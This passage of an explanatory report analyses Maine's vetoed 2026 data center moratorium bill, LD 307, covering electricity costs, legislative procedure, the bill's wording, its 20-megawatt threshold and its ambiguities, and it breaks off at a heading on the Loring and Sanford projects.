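# Maine's LD 307: what the 2026 data center moratorium bill would have done and how it passed

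## Background: data centers, electricity and lawmaking in Maine

LD 307 was a bill in the Maine Legislature that would have temporarily stopped state and municipal permits for data centers with a load of 20 megawatts or more. The moratorium would have lasted until November 1, 2027, while a new 13-member council studied where such facilities should go, according to the governor's veto message (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). Both chambers enacted the bill on April 14, 2026. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later, and the House failed to override the veto on April 29 (Budion, 2026). No other state had a similar moratorium.

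### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, including artificial intelligence. The computers and their cooling equipment use a lot of electricity, and many facilities also use water for cooling. Data centers accounted for 1.9 percent of US electricity demand in 2018 and 4.4 percent in 2023, and forecasts for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 percent, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026).

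LD 307 classified data centers by their load, the power they draw, in megawatts. Power is the rate at which a facility uses electricity, and one megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts. Utilities bill households for energy, which is measured in kilowatt-hours. A device that draws one kilowatt for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour.

A facility drawing a steady 20 megawatts would use about 175,000 megawatt-hours in a year. That is roughly 1.5 percent of the electricity Maine customers bought in 2024, based on the sales total in *Maine Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) from the EIA, the federal government's energy statistics agency. It is also about what 26,500 households would use at 550 kilowatt-hours a month, the amount Maine officials use for a typical bill. Both figures are upper limits, since few facilities run at full power all year. Twenty megawatts is small compared with the state's 5,586 megawatts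 of generating capacity, though the wires and substations near a particular site might still need expensive work.

### How one large customer changes other people's bills

A Maine electric bill consists mainly of a supply charge for the power itself and a delivery charge for the lines, poles and substations that carry it. At the rates in the Maine Office of the Public Advocate's *Current Residential Energy Pricing Index* (2026), a household that used 550 kilowatt-hours in March 2026 paid Central Maine Power $169.41, including about $99 for delivery.

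Much of the cost of delivering electricity is fixed, because a utility has to maintain a line however much power it carries. Customers, or ratepayers, share this cost through their bills, at rates that the state's Public Utilities Commission (PUC) regulates. A large new customer gives the utility more sales over which to spread its costs, but may also add to those costs.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its grid and delivers 1 million megawatt-hours, so customers pay an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for delivery. A new data center then uses another 200,000 megawatt-hours a year. If serving it adds only $5 million a year to the utility's costs, the average falls to 8.75 cents. If it adds $20 million, the average stays at 10 cents. If the data center needs new lines and substations costing $40 million a year, the average rises to about 11.7 cents. If it closes after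 the utility has built them, the original customers must cover the whole $140 million a year, or 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. Utility regulators call such unused equipment a stranded asset.

Evidence supports both outcomes. Rivera Rivota and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2024, states with faster growth in demand generally had smaller price increases, and in some of them prices fell after inflation. They also cite an analysis which found that ratepayers in seven states on the mid-Atlantic grid were billed $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects to connect data centers. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because utilities in the first case were spending mainly to refurbish existing equipment, which extra sales helped to pay for, while the data centers in the second case needed new lines.

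Regulators can charge a large customer for the upgrades it causes instead of spreading the cost across everyone's rates. Oregon passed a law requiring a separate rate for data centers. Delaware paused new grid connections above 25 megawatts while it worked out its own rate, a narrower moratorium than the one LD 307 would have imposed.

Supply costs are shared across a wider area than delivery costs. Maine buys power through a wholesale market that covers all of New England, and some wholesale markets also make capacity payments, which pay power plants to commit to being available in the future. In the mid-Atlantic market, the capacity price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024 to $329 for 2026, in large part because of expected demand from data centers. Heather Sanborn, Maine's public advocate, whose office represents ratepayers, warned of a similar effect in New England in the Penobscot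 Bay Pilot's *Maine treads lightly amid AI data center expansion*. Data centers elsewhere in the region could raise Maine's costs however careful the state was, and a moratorium in one state could not prevent that.

In July 2026, this concern was still about the future. ISO-NE, which runs the New England grid, had less than 300 megawatts of large projects in formal study and expected minimal impact before 2027 or 2028 (ISO-NE, 2026).

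### Maine before the bill

Electricity in Maine was already expensive. The $169.41 bill of March 2026 had been $149.73 a year earlier, and in the Bangor district of Versant Power, the other big utility, the bill had risen from $155.80 to $184.07. Maine homes paid an average of 24.29 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, compared with 16.48 cents for US homes, according to EIA's *Table 2.10. Average Price of Electricity to Ultimate Customers by End-Use Sector*. The state's average price across all customers had risen 55 percent over the preceding decade, the third-fastest rise in the country, according to The Maine Monitor's *Maine’s electricity prices grew at the third fastest rate in the country*.

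Data centers had little to do with Maine's rising grid costs, which Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute to aging equipment, new transmission projects, more expensive materials and storms. Recovery from the winter storms of 2024 alone was costing the average Central Maine Power household about $20 a month. The bill's supporters feared that data centers would add to these costs.

When the bill passed, Maine House Democrats noted in a press release, *Legislature sends bill establishing temporary pause on data centers*, that the state had no large data center in operation. It had a handful of small ones. But developers had been looking at Maine, where old industrial sites offered the land or empty buildings they needed, with heavy electrical connections close by.

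Wiscasset, a coastal town of about 4,000 people, had such a site: 300 acres of town-owned land next to the former Maine Yankee nuclear plant, whose substation and high-voltage lines are still there. The Daily Yonder's *How a data center derailed $240,000 for affordable housing in rural Maine* (2026) reconstructed the events from public records. The town's economic development director was discussing a data center by November 2024, two days after the county awarded the town $240,000 in federal money to plan housing on the same land. The county withdrew the award in May 2025. In August the town manager signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer that kept the developer's name and the facility's expected power and water use from the public. Residents did not learn of the plan, by then a $5 billion project, until September. They organized against it, and in November the selectboard, the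 town's governing board, paused the talks.

Lewiston's proposal was much smaller and failed faster. MillCompute wanted to put a $300 million AI data center into 85,000 square feet of Bates Mill No. 3, a vacant downtown building. The Maine Monitor reported its size as 24 megawatts, just above the threshold later set in LD 307. The city administrator had signed a non-binding letter of intent in June 2025, but councilors told reporters they did not see the details until November. The public got the details six days before the vote, according to The Maine Monitor's *The secretive plan for a Maine data center collapsed in 6 days*.

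The terms made the plan less appealing. The developer asked for a 90 percent tax break for the first ten years, instead of the usual 75 percent, and the city expected about 30 jobs in a complex where a bank's call center had once employed more than 1,000 people. One councilor, Scott Harriman, received over 100 emails and calls, only one of them in favor. The council rejected the plan 7–0 on December 16, 2025, according to Mainebiz's *Lewiston says ‘no’ to proposed AI data and technology center*.

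Secrecy hurt the proposals in both places as much as concerns about electricity did. Wiscasset residents objected to the nondisclosure agreement and the use of public land. People in Lewiston complained about the lack of notice, the downtown location, and possible effects on air and water. The backlash to a couple of local proposals then helped the moratorium move quickly through the Legislature, according to the Associated Press report in WBUR's *The data center boom meets resistance in Maine* (2026).

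Local opposition stopped some data center projects in Maine, but at least one failed for commercial reasons. Bangor Daily News' *$300M data center at former Millinocket paper mill is canceled* (2025) reports that the developer of the 60-megawatt project could not attract the AI customer it wanted because the site could not provide enough power. Sarah Woodbury of Maine Conservation Voters, an environmental group that backed the bill, emphasized local opposition, saying in Inside Climate News' *Maine Presses Pause on Large Data Centers* that whenever a community had tried to get a data center, the town had rebelled.

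### How a bill becomes law in Maine

A Maine bill can start as a concept draft, which has a title and a general aim but no legal text. Its summary includes the standard phrase "concept draft pursuant to Joint Rule 208", as in a 2026 budget bill listed by BillTrack50 (2026). A committee usually writes the text later.

Most bills go to a joint committee of three senators and ten House members. According to the Maine Legislature's *Follow A Bill Through the Legislature*, the committee holds a public hearing and then discusses the bill in work sessions, where it can write an amendment that replaces the bill's entire substance. When the bill is a concept draft, people may therefore testify before anyone has written the provisions that the Legislature will vote on.

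The committee finishes by voting on a recommendation, called a report. When members disagree, they issue a divided report. A majority may recommend "ought to pass as amended" and a minority "ought not to pass", or groups of members may back rival amendments. The full House and Senate then choose which report, if any, to accept.

Each chamber later votes on engrossment, which settles the wording by combining the bill and its adopted amendments into one document. Enactment is the final vote on that document, held first in the House and then in the Senate, and most bills need only a simple majority. Both chambers must agree on identical text. If one amends what the other has passed, the bill goes back for another vote. This can happen several times, and the bill dies if the chambers never agree.

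Bills that cost the state money face another obstacle. Nonpartisan staff estimate the cost in a fiscal note. If the money would come from the General Fund, the state's main account, the Senate places the bill on a holding list called the Special Appropriations Table after the House has enacted it. The bill stays there until late in the session, when legislators know how much money remains.

Many bills never leave the special appropriations table. In 2025 it held 292 bills that would have cost more than $2 billion over two years, and legislators had about $7.2 million to spend, according to The Maine Monitor's *The Legislature enacted 116 bills on the special appropriations table*. Most of the 116 passed with their funding sharply cut or removed. In 2024, fewer than one in ten bills on the table became law, according to Davis (2024) in *Less than 10% of bills on the Legislature’s 2024 ‘appropriations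 table’*. Sponsors therefore have good reason to look for money outside the General Fund.

Once both chambers have enacted a bill, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. A vetoed bill returns to the chamber where it began. An override requires two-thirds of the members present and voting in each chamber, so the veto stands if the first chamber falls short.

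An ordinary law takes effect 90 days after the Legislature adjourns. Industrial Info Resources gives April 30 as the 2026 adjournment date, so ordinary laws from that session would take effect in late July. An emergency law takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, unless its text names another date, but it needs the votes of two-thirds of all members elected to each chamber, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against it. If a moratorium passes as an ordinary law, officials can keep issuing permits until the 90 days are up, unless the law applies retroactively.

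## What the bill would have prohibited

The moratorium consisted of three sentences, one that imposed the ban, one that defined "data center" and one that repealed the whole section on a fixed date. They form section 1 of the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, which the energy committee wrote to replace a concept draft. The bill history in LegiScan's *ME LD307* shows that the House changed that amendment once before the final votes. The change only moved the study council's $95,000 cost off the General Fund, according to the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for House Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"*, so section 1 reached the governor as the committee had written it.

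### The public bodies that had to stop

The ban would have applied to public bodies, not to developers. Nothing in the text forbade anyone to build, so a developer that already held every approval it needed could have kept building throughout the moratorium. Summaries nonetheless often described a pause on construction, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond did in *Maine Could Ban New Data Centers*.

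The clause covered "a municipality, a quasi-independent state entity or any agency of the State". Municipalities grant zoning and land use approvals and issue building, fire safety and electrical permits, according to *Data Center Deployment in Maine*, a guide for developers by the law firm Foley Hoag. In the parts of Maine that have no town government, developers may have to go to the state's Land Use Planning Commission instead. The ban would have applied in those areas too, because the commission is a state agency. The most important agency for a data center is the Department of Environmental Protection (DEP), which issues every state permit on Foley Hoag's list.

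"Quasi-independent state entity" is a term from existing law. In the Maine Legislature's *§12021. Definitions*, it means an independent board, commission or agency that the Legislature created for a governmental purpose and that gets at least some of its revenue from taxes or fees. The same statute lists two dozen bodies that must follow its reporting rules, including the University of Maine System, the Maine Turnpike Authority and the Loring Development Authority. The definition applies only to its own part of the statutes, and Amendment A did not refer to it, but it is fairly safe to infer that the committee meant the same thing.

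The bill's effect on local water and sewer districts is less clear. Maine generally treats them as quasi-municipal bodies, separate from the towns they serve. The rival text, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, covered "a quasi-municipal entity", but Amendment A did not. Read literally, Amendment A would have let a sewer district approve a data center's connection while barring a neighboring town from accepting the center's building plans.

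### Applications and approvals

The bill would have barred officials from accepting applications or issuing "a permit, certificate or other approval". The ban on issuing permits alone would have stopped new projects. The ban on accepting applications would have made the delay much longer for some projects by also preventing a queue from forming.

A data center that wants to release cooling water into a river needs a wastewater discharge license. DEP's review takes 210 to 270 days, according to slides from the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026), the study body Governor Mills set up after her veto. If DEP could have reviewed the application during the moratorium and withheld only the final license, the developer might have received the license on November 1, 2027. Under Amendment A, the review could not have begun until that day, and the license would have come between late May and late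 July 2028.

During the moratorium, developers could still have studied a site's wetlands, wildlife habitat, water supply and background noise. They normally do this work before applying, and it doesn't require officials to accept an application.

A project needs a state site permit if it disturbs more than 20 acres or creates more than three acres of hard surface such as roofs and pavement. Work in or beside a wetland needs another permit, and backup generators usually need an air emissions license. A data center in an old mill might disturb too little land to need the site permit, but it would still need local permits and probably the air license.

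"Other approval" was a catch-all with unclear limits. Wiscasset's proposal involved town-owned land, and a vote to lease public land for a data center looks like an approval for its development. Lewiston's developer wanted a tax break, which is more doubtful because it helps pay for a project without giving permission for it. Amendment B explicitly named leases and dealt with state financial incentives in a separate clause. Under Amendment A, officials or a court would have had to decide whether "other approval" covered leases or tax breaks.

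The ban covered approvals for "development, construction or operation", but the bill did not define those terms. In ordinary use, development would include zoning and site permits, construction would include building permits, and operation would include the air and wastewater licenses that a finished facility needs to run. Because the ban covered operation, a developer with valid building permits could have finished a data center but been unable to open it for lack of one license. The governor's veto message described the project in Jay as having received "several permits", which suggests that it still needed others.

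### What counted as a data center

The definition covered any facility in Maine that mainly houses electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, and that uses environmental controls, such as cooling, for that equipment. The facility could be a separate building or part of a larger one.

The definition applied regardless of who owned the computers or whether they were used for artificial intelligence. A university's supercomputer or a bank's servers would have counted if they were large enough, and a cryptocurrency mine very probably would have too. The Advisory Council's slides class these mines as data centers and list their demand as 5 megawatts to more than 100. A mine's owner might have argued that the definition required both processing and storing data, and that its machines process a lot but store very little, but this argument seems weak because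 every computer stores something.

The bill covered facilities "within a larger structure", which mattered because developers in Maine were looking at empty mills. The Lewiston developer, which planned to use space in a mill building, could not have avoided the ban on the grounds that its data center would fill only part of the building. The same phrase probably protected ordinary factories. If a paper mill has a server room, the "facility" is the server room, and the power that the paper machines use should not count toward the limit. The bill did not specify how to measure "primarily", whether by floor space, equipment value or electricity use.

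Section 2 of the amendment, which created the study council, repeated the definition without a size limit. The council could therefore have studied small data centers that the moratorium would not have covered.

The moratorium would have applied at "20 megawatts or more", although the committee did not define "load". Many accounts got the limit slightly wrong. Reuters reported in Insurance Journal's *Maine Legislature Approves First State Moratorium on Big Data Centers* (2026) that the bill covered facilities requiring "more than 20 megawatts". Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) used "larger than 20 megawatts". The bill's own supporters repeated that phrase seven months later in a Maine Senate Democrats press release, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers* (Butts, 2026).

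The difference affects only a facility of exactly 20 megawatts, but a developer trying to stay within the limit might well choose that round number. Under the actual text, officials could have approved a facility of 19.9 megawatts but not one of 20.

### Other laws and applications already under review

The ban would have applied "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary", so it would have overridden the statutes and ordinances under which officials normally process applications. A town that wanted a large data center could not have opted out by passing its own ordinance.

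It is less clear whether the same words would have overridden Maine's protection for pending applications. Under the Maine Legislature's *§302. Construction and effect of repealing and amending Acts*, a new law does not affect applications already pending when it passes. An application becomes pending only after the reviewing body has checked at least once whether it meets the legal criteria for approval.

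Maine's highest court applied this rule strictly in March 2026, a month before LD 307 passed. Two companies had applied to grow medical cannabis in Scarborough. Before the town council considered their applications, it voted to require 1,000 feet between such facilities and homes, and it later rejected both companies under the new requirement. In *Shark Tank Strategies, LLC et al. v. Town of Scarborough*, Justice Connors (2026) wrote for the court that neither the staff's statement that the applications were complete nor a first reading before the council counted as a substantive review. By the same reasoning, a data center application that DEP had only checked for completeness would have had no protection from LD 307.

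A court could have ruled either way on an application already under review. As Connors noted, the protection does not apply when a new law has "clear and unequivocal language" extending it to pending proceedings. Amendment A did not mention pending applications. The state could have argued that "any provision of law" includes the rule on pending applications, and that the committee barred officials from issuing permits, as well as from accepting applications, to stop projects already under review. A developer could have answered that a stock phrase is not a clear statement, and that the ban on issuing permits still had a purpose because it stopped applications that officials had accepted but not yet reviewed.

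The court also held that the deciding date is when the new rule passes, not when it takes effect. That case concerned a town ordinance, but if the courts treated a state law the same way, a developer could not have protected an application by rushing it to a first review after LD 307 passed in the spring. The developer would have needed the permit itself before the ban began.

### How long the ban would have lasted

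The ban would have been in force for about 15 months, though news reports and legal summaries commonly described it as an 18-month moratorium. Beveridge & Diamond and *Maine Becomes First US State to Pass Data Center Moratorium* (Oladimeji, 2026) both used the 18-month figure.

Amendment A had no emergency clause and no preamble stating the facts of an emergency, as the constitution requires for emergency bills (FindLaw, *Maine Constitution Art. IV, Pt. 3, § 16*), so the usual 90-day wait after adjournment would have applied. The Maine Legislature's website dates adjournment to April 29, 2026, a day earlier than the trade report cited above. The 90 days ended on July 28, so the session's ordinary laws took effect on July 29, the date also given in the Maine Legislature's *Weekly Legislative Report* (2026).

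The ban would have run from July 29, 2026 to November 1, 2027, which is 460 days, or a little over 15 months. The 18-month figure probably came from counting from the final votes on April 14, 2026, which gives about 18 and a half months. But the ban would not have been in effect for the first 106 days after those votes, so officials could have kept accepting applications and issuing permits. Those 106 days might have been long enough to get a building permit, but not a wastewater license, which takes at least 210 days.

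The moratorium could not have taken effect until 90 days after the legislative session ended, whether the governor signed the bill or legislators overrode a veto. The Maine Attorney General (1976) concluded that the 90-day wait also applies to ordinary bills passed over a veto. JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* incorrectly reported that the moratorium would take effect immediately if the governor signed the bill.

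Supporters would have struggled to pass the ban as an emergency law. That required two-thirds of each chamber, or 24 senators and about 100 representatives, and on April 14 the bill had the support of only 21 senators and 79 representatives. The constitution also forbids emergency bills that infringe municipal home rule, the power of towns to run their local affairs. Opponents could have argued that a ban on municipal permits infringed that power.

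The bill would have barred approvals "prior to November 1, 2027", so the last day of the ban would have been October 31. Reuters also got the end date wrong, writing in its April 15 report and in Insurance Journal's *Maine Governor Blocks First State Freeze on New Data Centers* (2026) that the freeze would last until October 2027.

The ban would have been repealed automatically, whether or not the council had finished its report or the Legislature had passed new rules. Extending it would have required another law. Officials could have accepted applications again starting November 1.

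### What the text left alone or unclear

Amendment A would not have cancelled or suspended any permit that officials had already issued. A developer could have used its existing permits but could not have obtained any it still lacked.

The ban also did not cover private companies, so Central Maine Power and Versant Power could have studied a data center's connection to the grid and signed an agreement to supply it. If the agreement needed approval from the Public Utilities Commission, a state agency, the ban might have blocked that approval. Maine also has a few municipally owned utilities, and the text did not specify whether a connection agreement with one of them would have counted as a municipal "approval".

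The ban also would not have applied to federal agencies, such as the US Army Corps of Engineers, which reviews projects that fill wetlands. According to the Advisory Council's slides, federal, state and local reviews can run at the same time, so a developer could have sought federal permits during the moratorium. Those permits would not have replaced state and local approvals, but getting them early could have shortened the wait after the moratorium ended.

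The largest uncertainty is how the bill would have applied to expansions. If a 15-megawatt data center had applied to add 10 megawatts, the finished facility would have drawn 25, so the natural reading is that officials could not have approved the addition. But the text had no rule for expansions, and the owner could have argued that the application was for only 10 megawatts. An owner might also have added load without seeking approval, by replacing older racks in an approved building with racks of AI computers. The Advisory Council's slides cite a figure of 50 to 120 kilowatts or more for one such rack. At 100 kilowatts each, 200 racks draw 20 megawatts before cooling. If the replacement needed no new permit, officials would have had no application to refuse.

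A developer might also have split a project into two 19-megawatt buildings on neighboring lots. Amendment A had no rule for counting them together. Amendment B had the same size limit and end date, but it included such a rule and was more specific on several other points.

| Issue | Committee Amendment A | Committee Amendment B |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-municipal entities | Not listed | Listed |
| Permits approved but not yet final | No specific rule | Officials could not make them "finally effective" |
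| Leases | Only if a lease is an "other approval" | Listed |
| Several buildings on one site | No rule | Loads added together if under common ownership or control |
| State grants, loans and tax credits | No specific rule | Barred at 20 megawatts or more, unless already final and binding |
| Exemptions | None | Available from the Public Utilities Commission |

Amendment A had no exemptions or hardship waivers, and both chambers rejected a proposal to add an exemption process, according to News From The States' *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature*. Officials could not have exempted a project even if it had local support or its developer had already spent heavily.

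The bill set no penalty for an official who issued a forbidden permit or for a developer who used one, and it put no agency in charge of checking a project's size. The likely remedy was a lawsuit, since Maine permits can be appealed in court. A judge could have struck down a permit that a town had no power to issue, but only if someone with the right to sue had challenged it.

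## Why the limit was 20 megawatts and smaller facilities were left out

Representative Melanie Sachs, the Freeport Democrat who sponsored LD 307, gave several reasons for pausing large data centers, but she did not explain in her written testimony or her interviews with reporters why the limit should be 20 megawatts. The closest she came was to say that the bill should not hold up projects already well underway.

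### How the number entered the bill

When the energy committee held its public hearing on February 5, 2026, the draft of LD 307 had no moratorium or size limit and would only have created a study council. In *Testimony of Representative Melanie Sachs introducing LD 307*, Sachs (2026) argued that the "scale and load profile" of AI data centers could be unlike those of traditional commercial or industrial customers. That is a reason to treat very large users separately, but she did not suggest a size threshold.

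Legislators added the moratorium only after the hearing, according to the veto letter from the Maine Office of the Governor (2026), so other witnesses had no proposed size limit to respond to. In *Testimony in Support of LD 307*, Bowman (2026) endorsed the council on behalf of Central Maine Power and did not discuss one.

At a work session on February 12, Sachs proposed a moratorium on data centers with loads above 20 megawatts, to last until July 1, 2028, according to The Maine Monitor's *As data centers look to rural New England, Maine considers a moratorium* (2026). The 20-megawatt limit first appeared in this proposal, and the committee kept it but later changed the end date.

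When the committee voted on March 5, the Sun Journal reported that Sachs had designed the restriction to address future growth without impeding projects such as the one at the former Loring Air Force Base. This explains why the bill had a size limit, but not why the limit was 20 megawatts. The Loring developer had arranged for up to 26 megawatts and told The Daily Yonder that it would stay at 20 if it could not get a waiver. A 30-megawatt limit would have allowed the developer's full plan and still stopped a 100-megawatt AI facility.

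In interviews after the bill passed, Sachs again discussed the pause but not the 20-megawatt limit. She told Bloomberg Government that other states had let the industry grow quickly and were now trying to "claw back" their policies (*Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). "It's not that there's no place for data centers in Maine," she said in an Associated Press report carried by WBUR (2026). The amendment and its official summary include no reason for the limit, though Sachs or a colleague may have explained it aloud during the committee's weeks of work sessions.

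Wannie Park, who runs the AI software company Pado AI, offered a different justification in IT Brew's *Maine’s data center moratorium suspends large projects* (2026). Park said that the market was splitting between huge facilities for training AI models and small ones, and that Maine's growth would come from the small ones. If so, the limit would have spared the part of the industry most likely to come to Maine. But Park commented after the final votes, and nothing suggests that the committee chose 20 megawatts for this reason.

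### Possible models for the figure

One possible source of the 20-megawatt limit is a federal proceeding. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, to consider new rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts. Colan (2026), in *Testimony Before the Energy, Utilities and Technology Committee*, described this proceeding to the committee on behalf of Maine's Department of Energy Resources one week before Sachs proposed her limit.

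However, Colan did not mention the federal threshold, and neither did Sachs in her testimony or in the interviews above. The matching numbers and the timing make a connection plausible but don't prove it. Twenty is also a round number that a committee could easily have chosen on its own.

Other proposals used similar thresholds. Delaware's pause on grid connections applied above 25 megawatts, and activists in Ohio were collecting signatures for a permanent ban on data centers above the same size. A federal proposal printed in the Congressional Record (2026) in March would have required data centers with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts to report their energy and water use. In Maine, a 25-megawatt limit would have exempted a project the size of Lewiston's, which was 24 megawatts.

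In 2025, the Legislature set a different kind of limit in a law about data centers that buy power from a generator on the same industrial site. The law allows certain generators in northern Maine to use no more than 25 percent of their rated capacity to serve data centers, according to the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2025). A 100-megawatt generator could therefore supply data centers with up to 25 megawatts, and a 40-megawatt generator up to 10.

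Legislators passed the 2025 law because they feared that one exceptionally large load could crowd out other businesses, according to *Testimony in Support LD 307* (Most, 2026). A percentage suits that concern because it reserves most of a particular generator's capacity for other customers. A fixed number was simpler for LD 307, which applied statewide. But 20 megawatts might be easy to supply at an old mill with a large substation and very hard at the end of a rural line, and the bill would have treated both sites the same way.

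### What fell on each side of the limit

Every data center operating in Maine had a capacity far below 20 megawatts. The industry tracker Baxtel listed 12 sites in the state, most of them small and concentrated around Portland and Brunswick (Yaout, 2026, *Maine Set to Become First State to Freeze Large Data Center Construction*). The largest in operation, at 340 Cumberland Avenue in Portland, had a capacity of 3 megawatts. Another tracker, cited in CoStar's *Maine nears tighter oversight of energy-intensive data centers*, listed nine.

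The limit also protected computing that most people would not call a data center, such as a server room in a hospital, university or company office. A hospital server room with 50 racks, each drawing 10 kilowatts, would draw half a megawatt before cooling, one-fortieth of the limit. Without a size limit, the town could not have issued a building permit for that room until November 2027.

Existing data centers would have had similar trouble. For example, a 3-megawatt facility could not have obtained a new license for its backup generators if it needed one.

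Developers had planned 24 megawatts in Lewiston and 60 in Millinocket before both projects failed, and Yaout put the proposed Sanford facility at 100 to 300 megawatts. Apart from Loring, which was starting small and hoped to grow, none of these projects or the existing data centers fell between 3 and 24 megawatts. Loring aside, a limit of 10 megawatts would have covered and exempted the same facilities. The choice of 20 mattered mainly to Loring and to any developer who might have planned a mid-sized project later.

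Sachs told IT Brew in April that there were no current plans in Maine for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. This is hard to reconcile with the Sanford proposal, which her committee had been discussing since February.

The table below converts megawatts into yearly energy use by multiplying by the 8,760 hours in a year. It uses the background section's official figures for Maine's total electricity sales in 2024 and for monthly household use (550 kilowatt-hours).

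| Steady draw | Example | Megawatt-hours a year | Equivalent Maine households | Share of Maine's 2024 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MW | Largest data center operating in Maine | 26,280 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 20 MW | The limit in LD 307 | 175,200 | 26,500 | 1.5% |
| 100 MW | Low estimate for Sanford | 876,000 | 133,000 | 7–8% |
| 300 MW | High estimate for Sanford | 2,628,000 | 398,000 | More than 20% |

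Other accounts give a smaller number of homes for the same 20 megawatts. Development Docket's *Maine's Nation-First Data-Center Moratorium Sits on Gov. Mills' Desk* (2026) put it at about 16,000 because it used the average US home's consumption of about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. The Maine figure works out to 6,600 kilowatt-hours a year per home.

The table assumes that a facility runs at full power all year. Data centers come closer to this than most customers do because their demand tends to be steady in every season, according to *Testimony Before the Energy, Utilities and Technology Committee* (Colan, 2025), given when legislators were considering the earlier law. A 20-megawatt facility that averaged 80 percent of full power would use about 140,000 megawatt-hours, or 1.2 percent of the state's sales.

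Twenty megawatts is tiny compared with the total demand of US data centers, which was more than 50 gigawatts in 2025, according to Inside Climate News, or more than 2,500 times the Maine limit. But Maine's electricity system is small, so a few facilities just above the limit would have added noticeably to its demand.

Under LD 307, facilities below the limit would still have needed all the usual permits, and towns and cities could have imposed stricter rules, such as pausing a 5-megawatt project. Bangor's city council passed a six-month moratorium on data center development the day before the Legislature's final votes, according to Bloomberg Government.

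### What "load" could mean

The limit was less precise than it looked because the committee did not define "load". Even specialists described the limit differently. JURIST wrote of data centers that "consume" 20 megawatts, Inside Climate News referred to their "electricity demand", and TechInsights' *The Maine Event* (2026) referred to their "capacity".

The same data center can have several different megawatt figures. For example, its computers might draw 17 megawatts at full power, with cooling and other equipment adding 5 megawatts on the hottest day. It might average 16 megawatts over the year and get 4 megawatts from its own generators at the peak. The owner might also plan a second phase that would bring the site to 30 megawatts.

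| Reading of "load" | Megawatts | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Average use over the year | 16 | No |
| Computers alone, at full power | 17 | No |
| Power taken from the grid at the peak | 18 | No |
| Total use at the peak | 22 | Yes |
| Total use after the planned second phase | 30 | Yes |

The 20-megawatt limit is most naturally read as a facility's total power use at its peak. Utilities have to size wires and substations for the highest demand, so an annual average would miss much of the strain on the grid. The total also seems to include power for cooling as well as for computers, because the bill defined a data center as a facility that uses equipment to control its environment.

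The argument for counting only grid power is stronger, because supporters worried about other customers' bills, and a data center that generates most of its own electricity may need fewer new power lines. Under this reading, a 60-megawatt facility with 45 megawatts of its own gas generation would have a load of 15 megawatts, below the 20-megawatt limit, and could go ahead.

The bill referred to the data center's load, not the load it placed on the grid, and the study council was also supposed to examine emissions, water and land use. On-site generation doesn't remove those concerns, and burning gas adds to the emissions. Legislators also seem to have assumed that the ban would still apply to a project with its own power plant. The Sanford proposal included on-site generation, yet the committee discussed whether it would qualify for an exemption, and Senator Matt Harrington, the Republican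 who represented Sanford, said the bill would kill the project.

The rival committee text, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* (Committee Amendment B), supports the same reading. It applied the 20-megawatt limit to "electric demand", defined as a data center's projected or current electricity usage. A separate clause capping later increases at exempted projects specified demand "delivered through the facilities of a transmission and distribution utility", so the drafters evidently knew how to refer to grid power alone when they meant to. A court might give this limited weight, since the Legislature did not pass Amendment B.

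The difference would not have helped the project in Jay, which planned to take up to 25 megawatts from Central Maine Power in addition to its on-site solar power, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026).

Future growth is harder to classify. An unbuilt data center has no current load, so officials deciding on a construction permit would have had to use a projection. Amendment A set no time horizon for that projection. If a developer applied to build a 15-megawatt first phase and had an agreement with the utility for 40 megawatts, one town might have counted 15 and another 40. Amendment B expressly included projected demand but also set no time horizon.

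### Two buildings of 19 megawatts

Suppose a developer owns two adjoining lots and wants to put a 19-megawatt data center on each. Together they would draw 38 megawatts and, running steadily, use about 333,000 megawatt-hours a year, almost 3 percent of Maine's electricity sales.

Amendment A had no rule for adding buildings together, so the developer could have argued that officials were free to approve both. The bill applied the limit to "a data center", and its definition allowed a data center to be "a freestanding structure". Each building fits that description and is below 20 megawatts.

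A town could have answered that "facility" often means a group of buildings that operate as one. This argument would have been strongest if the two buildings shared a substation, a cooling system and a control room, or if the developer had described them to lenders as a single 38-megawatt project. It would have been weaker if each building had its own utility connection and customers. Because "facility" was undefined, the outcome would have depended on how an official, and perhaps later a judge, interpreted it.

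Amendment B calculated electric demand from the combined load "at a single site or contiguous parcels under common ownership or control". The two lots touch and have the same owner, so their total is 38 megawatts, and officials could not have approved either building unless the Public Utilities Commission granted an exemption. Putting each lot in the name of a separate company would not have avoided this if the developer controlled both companies.

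Amendment B's rule had limits too. If the developer had chosen two lots on opposite sides of town, the parcels would not have been contiguous, and each building would probably have counted separately. The rule was also unclear about unrelated businesses sharing a site. If two companies had each rented space in the same old mill for a 12-megawatt data center, the mill would arguably have been "a single site" with a combined load of 24 megawatts. But the definition measured the usage of "the data center", and each company could have said it was responsible only for its own usage.

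Splitting a project would have been more useful to a mid-sized developer than to one planning a very large AI facility. Reaching 100 megawatts would have taken at least six 19-megawatt buildings, and a developer would have had trouble presenting six neighboring buildings as unrelated facilities. With the moratorium due to last about 15 months, waiting might have been cheaper than redesigning the project and risking a lawsuit over its permits.

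## Loring and Sanford: two planned projects under the bill

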